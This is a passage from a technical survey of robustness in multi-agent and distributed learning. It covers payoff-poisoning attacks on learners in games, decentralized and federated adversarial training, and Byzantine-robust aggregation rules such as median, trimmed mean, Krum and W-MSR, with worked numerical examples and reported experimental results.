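$$T_i^{(t)}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{(t)}(a_j\mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The physical rules $T$ don't change, but the policies $\pi_j^{(t)}$ do, so the environment that agent $i$ experiences changes as well. This is the non-stationarity of multi-agent learning.

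Suppose a car at a junction gains 1 if it goes and the other car yields, loses 4 if it goes and the other car doesn't yield, and gets 0 for waiting. If the other car yields with probability $p$, going is worth $5p-4$ on average. At $p=0.9$ that is 0.5, so the car learns to go. If the other car's software changes and $p$ falls to 0.7, going is worth −0.5. The policy the first car learned now loses on average, although it was correct at the time and nobody has attacked the car. If the first car adapts, its new behavior may change what the other car learns, and in some games, such as variants of rock-paper-scissors, this process cycles forever.

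Learning does converge in some games, including the strongly monotone games studied in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). These games have a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by deviating alone, and known algorithms reach it even when each agent sees only its own payoffs. The attacker in the study falsifies the payoffs that one agent observes and does not interfere with the other agents.

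One example is two firms that choose their outputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a price of $10-0.05(x_1+x_2)$ and a cost of 1 per unit, each firm's best response is 90 units minus half the other's output, and the equilibrium is 60 units each. If the attacker makes firm 1's best response appear 10 units lower than it is, the firms settle at about 46.7 and 66.7 units. Firm 2's profit rises from 180 to about 222, although the attacker did not alter firm 2's data.

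The attack is cheap because the attacker can choose the false payoffs so that they match the true ones at the new resting point. Once the firms get there, almost nothing needs falsifying. Yao and colleagues prove that if the expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-2\alpha}$, the total falsification over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$T^{\,1-2\alpha/3}.$$

The faster the agents learn, the less the attacker has to interfere. The best possible rate in this setting is $\alpha=1/4$, which gives total interference of $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants. For a million rounds, that averages 0.1 per round, compared with about 0.63 for slow learners with $\alpha=0.05$.

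Slower learning also provides some protection. For one of the fastest known algorithms, Yao and colleagues prove that a version with rate $\alpha$ still reaches the true equilibrium if the total falsification stays below the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$, which is $T^{0.75}$ at the fastest setting, $\alpha=0.25$, and $T^{0.95}$ at $\alpha=0.05$. Their attack uses more falsification than these limits, and it is unknown whether an attack could succeed with an amount in between. In simulations with 10 to 100 firms, attacking one firm moved the resting point every time, though by less when there were more firms. The attack needed less falsification against faster learners, as the theory predicts.

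The attacker in these results must know the victim's payoff function, and the theorems cover only games that stay the same. When the participants change, slow learning has a drawback as a defence. The slow version's learning steps shrink in proportion to $t^{-0.9}$ and the fast version's in proportion to $t^{-0.5}$, so after 10,000 rounds they are about 1/4,000 and 1/100 of their original size. If a new competitor entered the market then, the slow-learning firms, which are the better protected ones, would take much longer to respond.

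## Adversarial training shared among many learners

Agents with a common goal can train a robust model together. Each agent simulates attacks on its own data and shares only the parameters it learns, so no single agent has to hold all the data or run all the training.

### Adversarial diffusion learning

Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Training Using Diffusion Learning*, introduced a version for agents that are connected in a network and draw their data from the same distribution. Their longer paper, *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023), lets each agent $k$ have its own data, its own norm $p_k$ and its own perturbation bound $\varepsilon_k$. The $K$ agents look for one set of parameters that solves

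$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{p_k}\le\varepsilon_k}L_k(\theta;x_k+\delta,y_k)\Big],$$

where $L_k$ is agent $k$'s loss and the positive weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. At step $n$, each agent does three things:

1. It takes a batch of its own data and looks for the alteration within its own bound that most increases its loss on each input: $\hat x_{k,n}=x_{k,n}+\hat\delta_{k,n}$.
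2. It takes a gradient step of size $\mu$ on the altered batch (written here for a single input): $\phi_{k,n}=\theta_{k,n-1}-\mu\,\nabla_\theta L_k(\theta_{k,n-1};\hat x_{k,n},y_{k,n})$.
3. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own result and its neighbours' results: $\theta_{k,n}=\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal N_k}a_{\ell k}\,\phi_{\ell,n}$.

The weights $a_{\ell k}$ that agent $k$ uses are non-negative and add up to one. Agents communicate only with their neighbours, but repeated averaging carries information across the whole network. A variant called consensus averages the neighbours' old parameters, then subtracts the gradient that the agent computed at its own old parameters.

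For some simple models, agents can find the worst alteration exactly. In logistic regression with labels of ±1 and an ℓ2 bound, it is $-\varepsilon_k\,y\,\theta/\|\theta\|$, which moves the input straight towards the wrong class. For neural networks, agents have to search for it approximately, using a method such as PGD or a single gradient step.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cao, Rizk and colleagues prove that the agents' parameters end up close together and that their average approaches a solution. The quality of that solution depends on the shape of the loss. In the table, $O(\mu)$ means at most a constant times $\mu$ when $\mu$ is small, $N$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest bound any agent uses.

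| Loss | What the network approaches | Error that remains | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (a single bowl) | The best robust model | Squared distance of $O(\mu)+O(\varepsilon)$ | Exponential |
| Convex (no separate valleys) | The lowest worst-case loss | Excess loss of $O(\mu)$ | $1/(\mu N)$ |
| Non-convex (neural networks) | A point where the worst-case loss is nearly level | Squared slope of $O(\mu)+O(\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(\mu N)$ |

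The $\varepsilon$ terms come from errors in the search for the worst alteration. In the strongly convex case, the term disappears if every agent finds a unique worst alteration exactly, which the convex result already assumes. Otherwise, one agent with a large bound weakens the guarantee for all of them, because the theorems use the largest $\varepsilon_k$ in the network.

Adversarial training also makes the proofs harder. A tiny change in the parameters can move the worst alteration from one side of the perturbation set to the other, so the gradient can jump. The usual smoothness condition therefore becomes

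$$\|\nabla J_k(\theta_2)-\nabla J_k(\theta_1)\|\le c\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|+O(\varepsilon),$$

where $J_k$ is agent $k$'s average worst-case loss. The hidden constants may be large. The proof measures alterations by their ℓ2 length, and two alterations of a CIFAR-10 image that both respect an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 can be about 3.5 apart.

For neural networks the guarantee is fairly weak, since a point where the gradient is nearly zero may still have a high worst-case loss. The support for using the method on them is mostly experimental.

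### Networked, isolated and centralised training

Cao, Rizk and colleagues split MNIST among 30 agents and CIFAR-10 among 25, so each CIFAR-10 agent had about 2,000 training images. Isolated agents trained only on their own share, while centralised training pooled all the data. The table gives robust accuracy under multi-step gradient attacks, averaged over the agents.

| Data and bound | Isolated | Centralised | Consensus | Diffusion |
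|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 2 | 74.00% | 85.92% | 86.16% | 86.19% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 75.42% | 90.13% | 91.84% | 91.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 33.64% | 55.04% | 61.47% | 60.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 15.91% | 30.48% | 42.22% | 39.05% |

Communication helped enormously compared with training alone. For agents that can't pool their data, this is the comparison that matters.

The lead over centralised training is more surprising, but the centralised baseline was weak. The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues, with a different network, has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a slightly larger ℓ∞ bound and under a stronger set of attacks. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, help explain the gap. They used 16 agents with batches of 128 images each, and gave centralised training a single batch of 2,048. These are their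 AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, for the version of each model that did best on validation data:

| Training method | Centralised | Consensus | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, plain gradient descent | 35.90% | 44.33% | 43.31% |
| PGD, gradient descent with momentum | 40.12% | 42.31% | 42.09% |
| TRADES, gradient descent with momentum | 43.20% | 46.18% | 46.12% |

Momentum, which carries over part of each previous parameter update, cut the networked methods' lead from about eight points to two. Cao, Yuan and Sayed also note that training with small batches typically reaches about 51% on this test without extra data. The original lead was therefore probably due in large part to plain gradient descent working badly with very large batches. A single learner that held all the data and could choose its batch size would probably still do better than the network.

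The agents don't all have to train the same way. When Cao, Rizk and colleagues had half of the CIFAR-10 agents train only on clean images, the consensus network's robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.03 fell from 42.22% to 29.26%. A network trained entirely on clean images had 0% robust accuracy, so agents that can't do adversarial training still gain a lot from neighbours that do.

When half of the agents trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 61.47% to 64.47%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 42.22% to 36.62%. Dividing the attacks among agents therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between norms that single models face.

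### Flat minima

Cao, Yuan and Sayed also studied whether networked training finds flatter minima, where the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away. Earlier work had linked flatness to robustness. They start all agents near a minimum and measure how far the average worst-case loss has risen after $n$ steps. A larger rise means that training escapes the minimum faster, which makes it less likely to stay in a sharp one. Up to smaller terms, the rise is

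$$\underbrace{\frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n)}_{\text{centralised}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n)+\mu^2 f(n)}_{\text{networked}},$$

where $B$ is each agent's batch size. The function $e(n)$ reflects noise from random batches. The extra term $f(n)$ is there because agents with different data pull the parameters in different directions, and it is at least as large for consensus as for diffusion.

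The advantage depends on large batches. With $\mu=0.01$, the coefficient $\mu^2$ is 0.0001. At $B=1$, $\mu/B$ is 0.01, so the extra term hardly matters. At $B=128$, $\mu/B$ is about 0.00008, so the two terms are of similar size. The advantage also requires the agents' local minima to differ, because $f(n)$ is zero when they coincide.

The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most of order $\mu^2$. With $\mu=0.01$ and a hidden constant of one, the limit is 0.0001, far below the usual bound of 8/255 (about 0.031). The appendix suggests that an order of $\mu^{8/7}$ would be enough, but that limit, about 0.005 here, is still well below 8/255.

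In the experiments, networked training found flatter minima than centralised training at ℓ∞ 3/255 and ℓ2 128/255. At ℓ∞ 8/255, its minima were sometimes sharper, but the networked models were still more robust. Centralised training had a higher training error at this bound, which explains the difference in robustness better than flatness does.

### The gap between training and new data

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the worst-case loss on new data and on the training data. For convex losses with a unique worst alteration, $K$ agents with $N$ examples each, and $T$ sufficiently small steps of size $\mu$, the gap for every agent is at most

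$$2c_1\,\mu T\Big(c_2\,\varepsilon+\frac{c_1}{KN}\Big).$$

The constant $c_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $c_2$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The proof examines how much the final parameters would change if one training example were different. Each step can add a little to that difference, and the attack adds more because the worst alteration may change too.

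Adding agents shrinks only the second term. If ten agents have 1,000 examples each, $\varepsilon=0.03$ and both constants are one, the bracket is 0.0301. With 100 agents it would be 0.03001, so the extra data barely improve the bound.

Training longer reduces the optimisation error, which falls like $1/(\mu T)$ before levelling off at $O(\mu)$, but it increases the generalisation bound. Ignoring constants, the sum is smallest when

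$$\mu T=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+1/(KN)}}.$$

For the ten agents with $\mu=0.01$, this suggests stopping after about 580 steps, compared with 10,000 if there were no attacks. The real constants are unknown, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Hosseini and colleagues recommend early stopping.

They tested the theory with logistic regression on artificial data, using ten agents with ten examples each. The gap grew with both $\varepsilon$ and $T$. It was smaller when all the agents were connected to each other than when they were isolated, which the bound doesn't capture.

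### Federated adversarial training

Federated learning uses a central server instead of links between agents. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it adversarially on its own data and returns the new parameters $\theta_k$. The server averages them in proportion to the number of examples $N_k$ that each client holds:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\frac{\sum_k N_k\,\theta_k^{t}}{\sum_k N_k}.$$

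Shared adversarial training works well when the clients' data are alike. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) tested it with five clients. They then gave each client most of the examples of a few classes and only a few examples of the others. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Data and network | Centralised | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
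|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 75% / 42% | 74.5% / 42% | 67% / 36% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 75% / 44% | 75% / 44% | 68.5% / 36% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 84.5% / 72% | 84% / 72% | 84% / 58% |

On EMNIST, robust accuracy fell by 14 points while clean accuracy barely changed, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss. The same was true of the loss on tissue images from a new hospital.

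The likely cause is that each client builds its attacks from its own data and its own copy of the model. As local training goes on, the attacks become more specialised and the clients' parameters drift apart. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that stronger training attacks increase this drift. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that adversarial training also widens the accuracy gap between clients.

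*Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) measured a clean accuracy of 10.97% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing, when each client held only one class. Giving all clients a shared subset of the data helped considerably, but participants often want to avoid making any data visible to everyone.

Other remedies keep the data separate. In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) have clients train on perturbations generated by other clients, so each one sees a wider range of attacks. Shah and colleagues start with many passes over the local data per round and gradually reduce the number. Many passes speed up early progress, but robust accuracy later drops as the clients' models drift apart. One pass per round gave better final accuracy, but training took about 800 rounds, compared with 300 for ordinary federated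 training.

They also penalise changes to parameters that matter to other clients. With ten clients and 50 local passes per round, this penalty raised the Network-in-Network model's robust accuracy after 50 rounds from 21.7% to 30.7%. For VGG-9 it made almost no difference (28.5% and 28.7%).

Zhu and colleagues instead change the server's averaging to give more weight to clients with low adversarial loss. The server multiplies their weight by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ relative to the others, or 1.2 when $\alpha=1/11$. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed across clients, robust accuracy rose from 32.56% to 37.14% under a 20-step PGD attack and from 29.17% to 31.66% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack gain was only 0.22 percentage points.

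The reweighted objective is a fairly tight lower bound on the original one. Every client keeps at least $1-\alpha$ of its original weight, so with $\alpha=1/11$ the true average worst-case loss is at most 1.1 times the reweighted value. The reweighting disadvantages clients whose data are hardest to defend, and in an open system these may well be clients in unusual conditions.

Limited computing power is another obstacle, since clients are often phones or other small devices. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses a one-step attack in training to reduce computation, although multi-step attacks generally produce more robust models. *DART* (2025) has clients train normally and moves the robustness training to the server. It targets common image corruptions, though, so it is not evidence of protection against an attacker.

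Shared training can also help attackers, because an adversarial example built on one client's model may work on another's. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee et al., 2026) studies how this transfer depends on the clients' data, and proposes a defence based on the finding that robustness from adversarial training can also transfer between clients.

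### When the network or the data change

Most of these results assume that the communication pattern stays the same, though not all of them need it to.

| Result | Does the communication graph have to stay fixed? |
|---|---|
| Convergence of adversarial diffusion and consensus | Yes. The proofs use one constant set of weights and a path between every pair of agents. |
| Faster escape from sharp minima | Yes, and any two neighbours must give each other equal weight. |
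| Generalisation bound | The theorem assumes it, but the argument seems to need only that each agent's weights add up to one at every step. |
| Federated adversarial training | No. Clients can miss rounds, but they all depend on the same trusted server. |

If the weights change, the convergence theorem no longer identifies a single target, because the weights determine how much each agent's data count. Suppose agent 1 gives its own parameters a weight of 0.9 and agent 2's a weight of 0.1, while agent 2 weights both equally. In the long run $\pi_1=5/6$ and $\pi_2=1/6$, so agent 1's data count five times as much. If agent 2 then raises the weight on its own parameters to 0.9, both count equally. The best shared model changes even though the data and the attacks stay the same. If a link fails and splits the network, each part converges to its own model and loses the benefit of the other's data.

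The agents' data may differ from one another, but each agent's distribution must stay the same over time. If it drifts, the network has to chase a moving target. With a strongly convex loss of curvature $\nu$, each step shrinks the distance to the target by a factor of about $1-\nu\mu$. If the target moves a distance $v$ per step, the network falls behind by up to about

$$\frac{v}{\nu\mu}.$$

With $\nu=1$, $\mu=0.01$ and $v=0.001$, the lag is 0.1. Raising $\mu$ to 0.05 cuts the lag to 0.02 but allows five times as much error from random batches. Early stopping and shrinking step sizes, which Hosseini and colleagues recommend for a fixed distribution, would increase the lag. Their bound also compares training data with new data from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee after the distribution shifts.

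If attacks exceed some agent's perturbation bound $\varepsilon_k$, the algorithm still converges, but the worst-case loss it minimises doesn't cover those attacks. Raising the bound at one agent as a precaution changes the shared objective and loosens the $\varepsilon$ terms for the whole network.

Finally, the participants must be honest. Cao, Rizk and colleagues explicitly exclude Byzantine agents, and *Lorica* (2025) notes that most federated adversarial training methods assume benign clients. If a neighbour with a weight of 0.2 reports a parameter 1,000 too high, the average rises by 200. No $\varepsilon_k$ prevents this, because the bounds apply to training inputs, not to messages between agents.

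## Compromised members and robust aggregation

A Byzantine agent can ignore the agreed rule and send different values to different neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, distinguish it from a malicious agent, which also breaks the rule but has to send every neighbour the same value. Which kind is possible depends on the medium, because a radio broadcast reaches all neighbours alike, while separate links let an agent report 5 to one neighbour and 50 to another.

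A perturbation bound describes compromised members badly because their false messages don't have to be close to the true ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of an attacker who replaces a word in a sentence or shifts a signal by some bits. The altered message is far from the original in the usual norms but can still look ordinary. Robust aggregation therefore assumes a limit on how many members are compromised and lets those members send any message.

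### Why averaging fails

Suppose five agents measure the same temperature. Four report 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, and the fifth reports 1,000. The average is 208. Dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves 10, 10 and 11, which average 10.33.

A filter for absurd values wouldn't be enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine member who knows the other reports can set any weighted average to any value, as long as its own weight isn't zero. To move the average in the example to 12, the fifth agent only has to report 5 × 12 − 40 = 20.

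Repeated averaging makes this worse. If the agents keep exchanging values and averaging all five, but the fifth always reports 20, the honest agents all hold 12 after one round. Their distance from 20 then shrinks by a fifth each round, so after $t$ rounds they hold

$$20-10\times0.8^{t},$$

which is 18.9 after ten rounds. LeBlanc and colleagues note that a single node can lead a whole network to any value simply by never updating. Adversarial diffusion learning has an averaging step of the same kind.

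### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

In distributed training, workers usually send gradients to a server, which averages them and updates the model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the average with one of two rules, applied to each coordinate of the gradient separately. The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean removes a share $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest. The median works if fewer than half of the workers are compromised, with some margin for noise. The trimmed mean needs $\beta$ to be at least the compromised share and below one half, so whoever runs the training has to choose an upper limit on that share in advance. Setting the limit too high reduces accuracy.

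They tested the median and the trimmed mean on handwritten digits with 40 machines, two of them bad. The bad machines replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$ and then computed their gradients correctly from the altered labels, so the gradients they sent had moderate values. Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad machines and 76.8% with them. With the bad machines included, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

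Some error is unavoidable even when all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. With $m$ machines, $n$ examples on each and a bad share $\alpha$, Yin and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With 100 machines, a tenth of them compromised, and 10,000 examples per machine, both terms are 0.001. Increasing the number of machines to 10,000 cuts the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first unchanged.

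Working coordinate by coordinate can also increase error in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, without strong assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters.

Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, a rule that treats each gradient as a whole. For $n$ workers of whom $f$ may be bad, the server scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses the gradient with the lowest score. In the temperature example with $f=1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. A report of 10 scores 0 + 1 = 1, the reports of 9 and 11 score 2 each, and the report of 1,000 scores almost two million, so Krum returns 10.

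The server sums distances only to each gradient's nearest neighbours because bad workers could exploit a sum over all gradients. Several could send remote vectors to drag the overall average away, and one more could submit exactly that average and be selected.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$ and honest workers whose data come from the same distribution. It also limits how noisy their gradients can be. With 17 workers, four of them bad, the typical noise in an honest gradient must be less than about a tenth of the true gradient's length. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless workers use larger and larger batches.

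### Reaching agreement without a server

Agents in a decentralised network have to filter for themselves. In the W-MSR rule (weighted mean subsequence reduced), each honest agent repeats three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It deletes the $F$ largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the values below its own.
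3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

With $F=1$, the agent at 11 in the temperature example deletes 1,000 and 9 and moves to the average of 11, 10 and 10.

If an agent has at most $F$ bad neighbours, step 2 discards any false value above every honest value, because such a value would remain only if $F$ other false values were at least as high. Honest agents' values therefore stay within the range of their starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues prove this for any network, but whether the agents also reach agreement depends on which agents are linked.

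Eight honest agents using $F=2$ can fail to agree even when their network is well connected by the usual measure. Suppose they form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. Splitting this network would require removing five agents. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, every agent discards the values of its two outside neighbours as extremes, so no agent ever changes its value. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a similar stalemate between two groups of any size joined one to one.

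Agreement depends on the network's $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Honest agents in a $(2F+1)$-robust network reach agreement if each has at most $F$ bad neighbours, even Byzantine ones. LeBlanc and colleagues give a counterexample showing that $2F$-robustness isn't always enough. If the whole network has at most $F$ malicious agents, the necessary and sufficient condition is $(F+1,F+1)$-robustness, which also counts how many agents have enough outside neighbours.

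The table gives the largest number of bad members out of 20 that each rule can tolerate. The W-MSR figure is for a network in which every agent is linked to every other.

| Rule | General limit | Out of 20 | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0 | |
| Median | Fewer than half | 9 | Enough data to keep noise small |
| Trimmed mean | The share cut from each end | 9 | A known limit on the bad share |
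| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 8 | A known limit, and precise gradients |
| W-MSR, malicious agents | Fewer than half | 9 | A known limit, and a robust network |
| W-MSR, Byzantine agents | Fewer than a third | 6 | The same, with $(F+1)$-robust links among honest agents |

The limit of a third also applies beyond W-MSR. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the classical result that honest agents can always agree only if the number of Byzantine agents is less than a third of the members and less than half of the network's connectivity.

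Sparse networks tolerate much less. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) reports that no network of $n$ agents is more than $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust, and that reaching that level takes many links. With 21 agents, at least 12 must all be linked to one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking a given network's robustness is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network. They also show that large random networks become $r$-robust at about the same density at which they become $r$-connected, so networks like the eight-agent example should be rare when links form at random. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) reports that relaying messages over several hops weakens the robustness requirement.

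### Messages between vehicles

Robust aggregation doesn't always beat adversarial training. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied simulated self-driving cars that share feature maps, the internal activations a neural network computes from laser scans. A compromised car adds a perturbation $\delta$ to its feature map, with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.1$, to make another car miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. The score is average precision, where 100 is perfect.

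With two cars, one of them compromised, the attack reduced the score from 82.19 to 7.55. Adversarial training on perturbed messages raised it to 83.44, slightly above the original 82.19. The next table shows results for four cars when the number of attackers in training differed from the number in the test.

| Attackers in training | No attacker | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
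| One | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| Two | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| Three | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

A model trained against three attackers scored 88.51 when three of the four cars were compromised. No rule in the previous table can guarantee anything at that ratio. The model probably scored this well because $\delta$ is bounded, so a slightly altered feature map still contains most of what the compromised car's sensors detected. The attack was also fairly weak. It took one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation, and a longer search might have done more damage.

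For defenders who don't know the threat model, Tu and colleagues tried having each car combine messages by taking their median instead of their mean. This raised the score under attack from 52.31 to 67.70 with four cars and from 76.18 to 86.30 with six. With two cars, the score reached only 12.8 because there was no honest majority. With six cars and no attacker, the median lowered the score from 92.94 to 90.75 because it discards useful information.

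### Deciding from subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues let an attacker arbitrarily rewrite up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages an agent receives, as long as $C$ is less than half of those messages. They train a policy that acts on $k$ randomly chosen messages. When deployed, the agent runs this policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the most common action. If actions are continuous, such as acceleration, it takes the median of each component.

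For continuous actions, the method requires more than half of the subsets to be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With ten agents, two false messages and $k=2$, 21 of the 36 subsets are clean. With $k=3$, only 35 of 84 are clean, so $k=2$ is the largest choice for which most subsets are clean. Choosing $k=1$ would tolerate four false messages out of nine, but each vote would rest on a single message.

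For discrete actions, the guarantee depends on the vote count. False messages can affect at most 15 of the 36 votes, so an action with 16 or more must have the support of at least one clean subset. For continuous actions, each component lies between values that clean subsets suggested. This is reassuring if those values are driving speeds of 40 and 50 mph, but less so if half of the clean subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and the rest suggest steering right, because a value in between could steer into the obstacle.

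Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents collecting food and ten distributors managing stock, with $k=2$. Rewards under one or two attackers were close to those with no attacker. With three, where the guarantee no longer holds, the method still did better than the alternatives. Agents trained against two learned attackers were no more robust than agents trained with no defence, and under strong attacks both sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. Tu and colleagues' cars faced small changes to true messages, whereas these agents faced arbitrary replacements, which probably explains most of the difference in results.

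Agents with their own sensors can also check what others send. In consensus sampling for shared perception, a car picks a few neighbours at random, combines their messages with its own data, and compares the result with what it detects alone. If the two roughly match, it accepts the group. Otherwise it draws again. With five neighbours, one of them compromised, six of the ten possible pairs are clean, so six independent draws include at least one clean pair with probability $1-0.4^6$, or 99.6%. With two compromised neighbours, only three pairs are clean, and the car needs 13 draws for a 99% chance of including one.

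The comparison is least useful when a car depends on others for information it can't sense itself. A cyclist hidden behind a corner appears only in other cars' messages, so an honest report of the cyclist causes the same kind of mismatch as a false one. A tolerance loose enough to accept the honest report may also accept a false one.

### When honest agents differ

Honest agents with unusual data look like outliers too. Suppose five agents report 10, 10, 10, 10 and 14, and one of them may be compromised. The honest average is 10 if the 14 is false and 11 if one of the 10s is false. Because the reports are identical in both cases, any aggregation rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove a lower bound for distributed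 training.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, work out how large the error is. They describe an aggregation rule by a constant $\kappa$ such that, whatever the bad workers send,

$$\|\hat g-\bar g\|^2\le\kappa V.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the rule's result, $\bar g$ is the average of the honest reports, and $V$ is the average squared distance of those reports from $\bar g$. The more the honest reports differ from each other, the further the result may be from their average. With $b$ bad workers out of $n$, no rule can have $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. This lower bound is 0.44 for four bad workers out of 17 and 2.33 for seven.

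Differences between honest gradients come from two sources. Random batches add noise with variance up to $\sigma^2$, and different local data add a squared difference of up to $G^2+B^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $\nabla f$ is the honest workers' average gradient. Ruan and colleagues show that the squared slope of the loss stops improving at around

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Momentum removes the $\sigma^2$ term because each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, in which independent noise mostly cancels. The $G^2$ term stays because a hospital with unusual patients has unusual gradients at every step. Ruan and colleagues prove that this residual error is unavoidable in the worst case, but their proof constructs an especially unhelpful rule for a given $\kappa$, so a specific rule such as the median may do better on a particular problem.

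One set of experiments trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, four of them compromised, and combined their updates using the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or the geometric median. Momentum helped under all three attacks tested, but the results still fell short of averaging the honest workers alone. When the workers' data differed greatly, a gap remained even without an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds the same pattern for a newer optimiser: momentum reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove the error from differing data.

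Differences between honest agents also lower the number of bad ones a system can survive. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the upper limit on the bad share as

$$\frac{f}{n}\le\frac{1}{B^2+2}.$$

This is one half when $B=0$, a quarter when $B^2=2$ and a tenth when $B^2=8$. The limit of "fewer than half" is therefore a best case, and the limit may be much lower for agents from different organisations.

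Bucketing is meant to make honest reports more alike. The server shuffles the workers into small groups, averages the reports within each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, the variance between honest averages roughly halves. But one bad worker corrupts its group's average, so two bad workers out of 20 can become two bad groups out of ten. Yin and colleagues criticise an earlier grouping method because it fails if every group contains one bad machine.

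A server with its own small, clean dataset can instead score each worker's update by how well it fits that data. Ruan and colleagues exclude these methods from their analysis because clean data are often unavailable. In a network without a server, the agents would also have to agree on whose data count as clean.

### Small coordinated deviations

Compromised members can get past the filters without sending extreme values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows that if they know the honest gradients, they can make the median and Krum produce an update in the wrong direction. In its example for the median, three honest members send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two compromised members send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction even though most members are honest.

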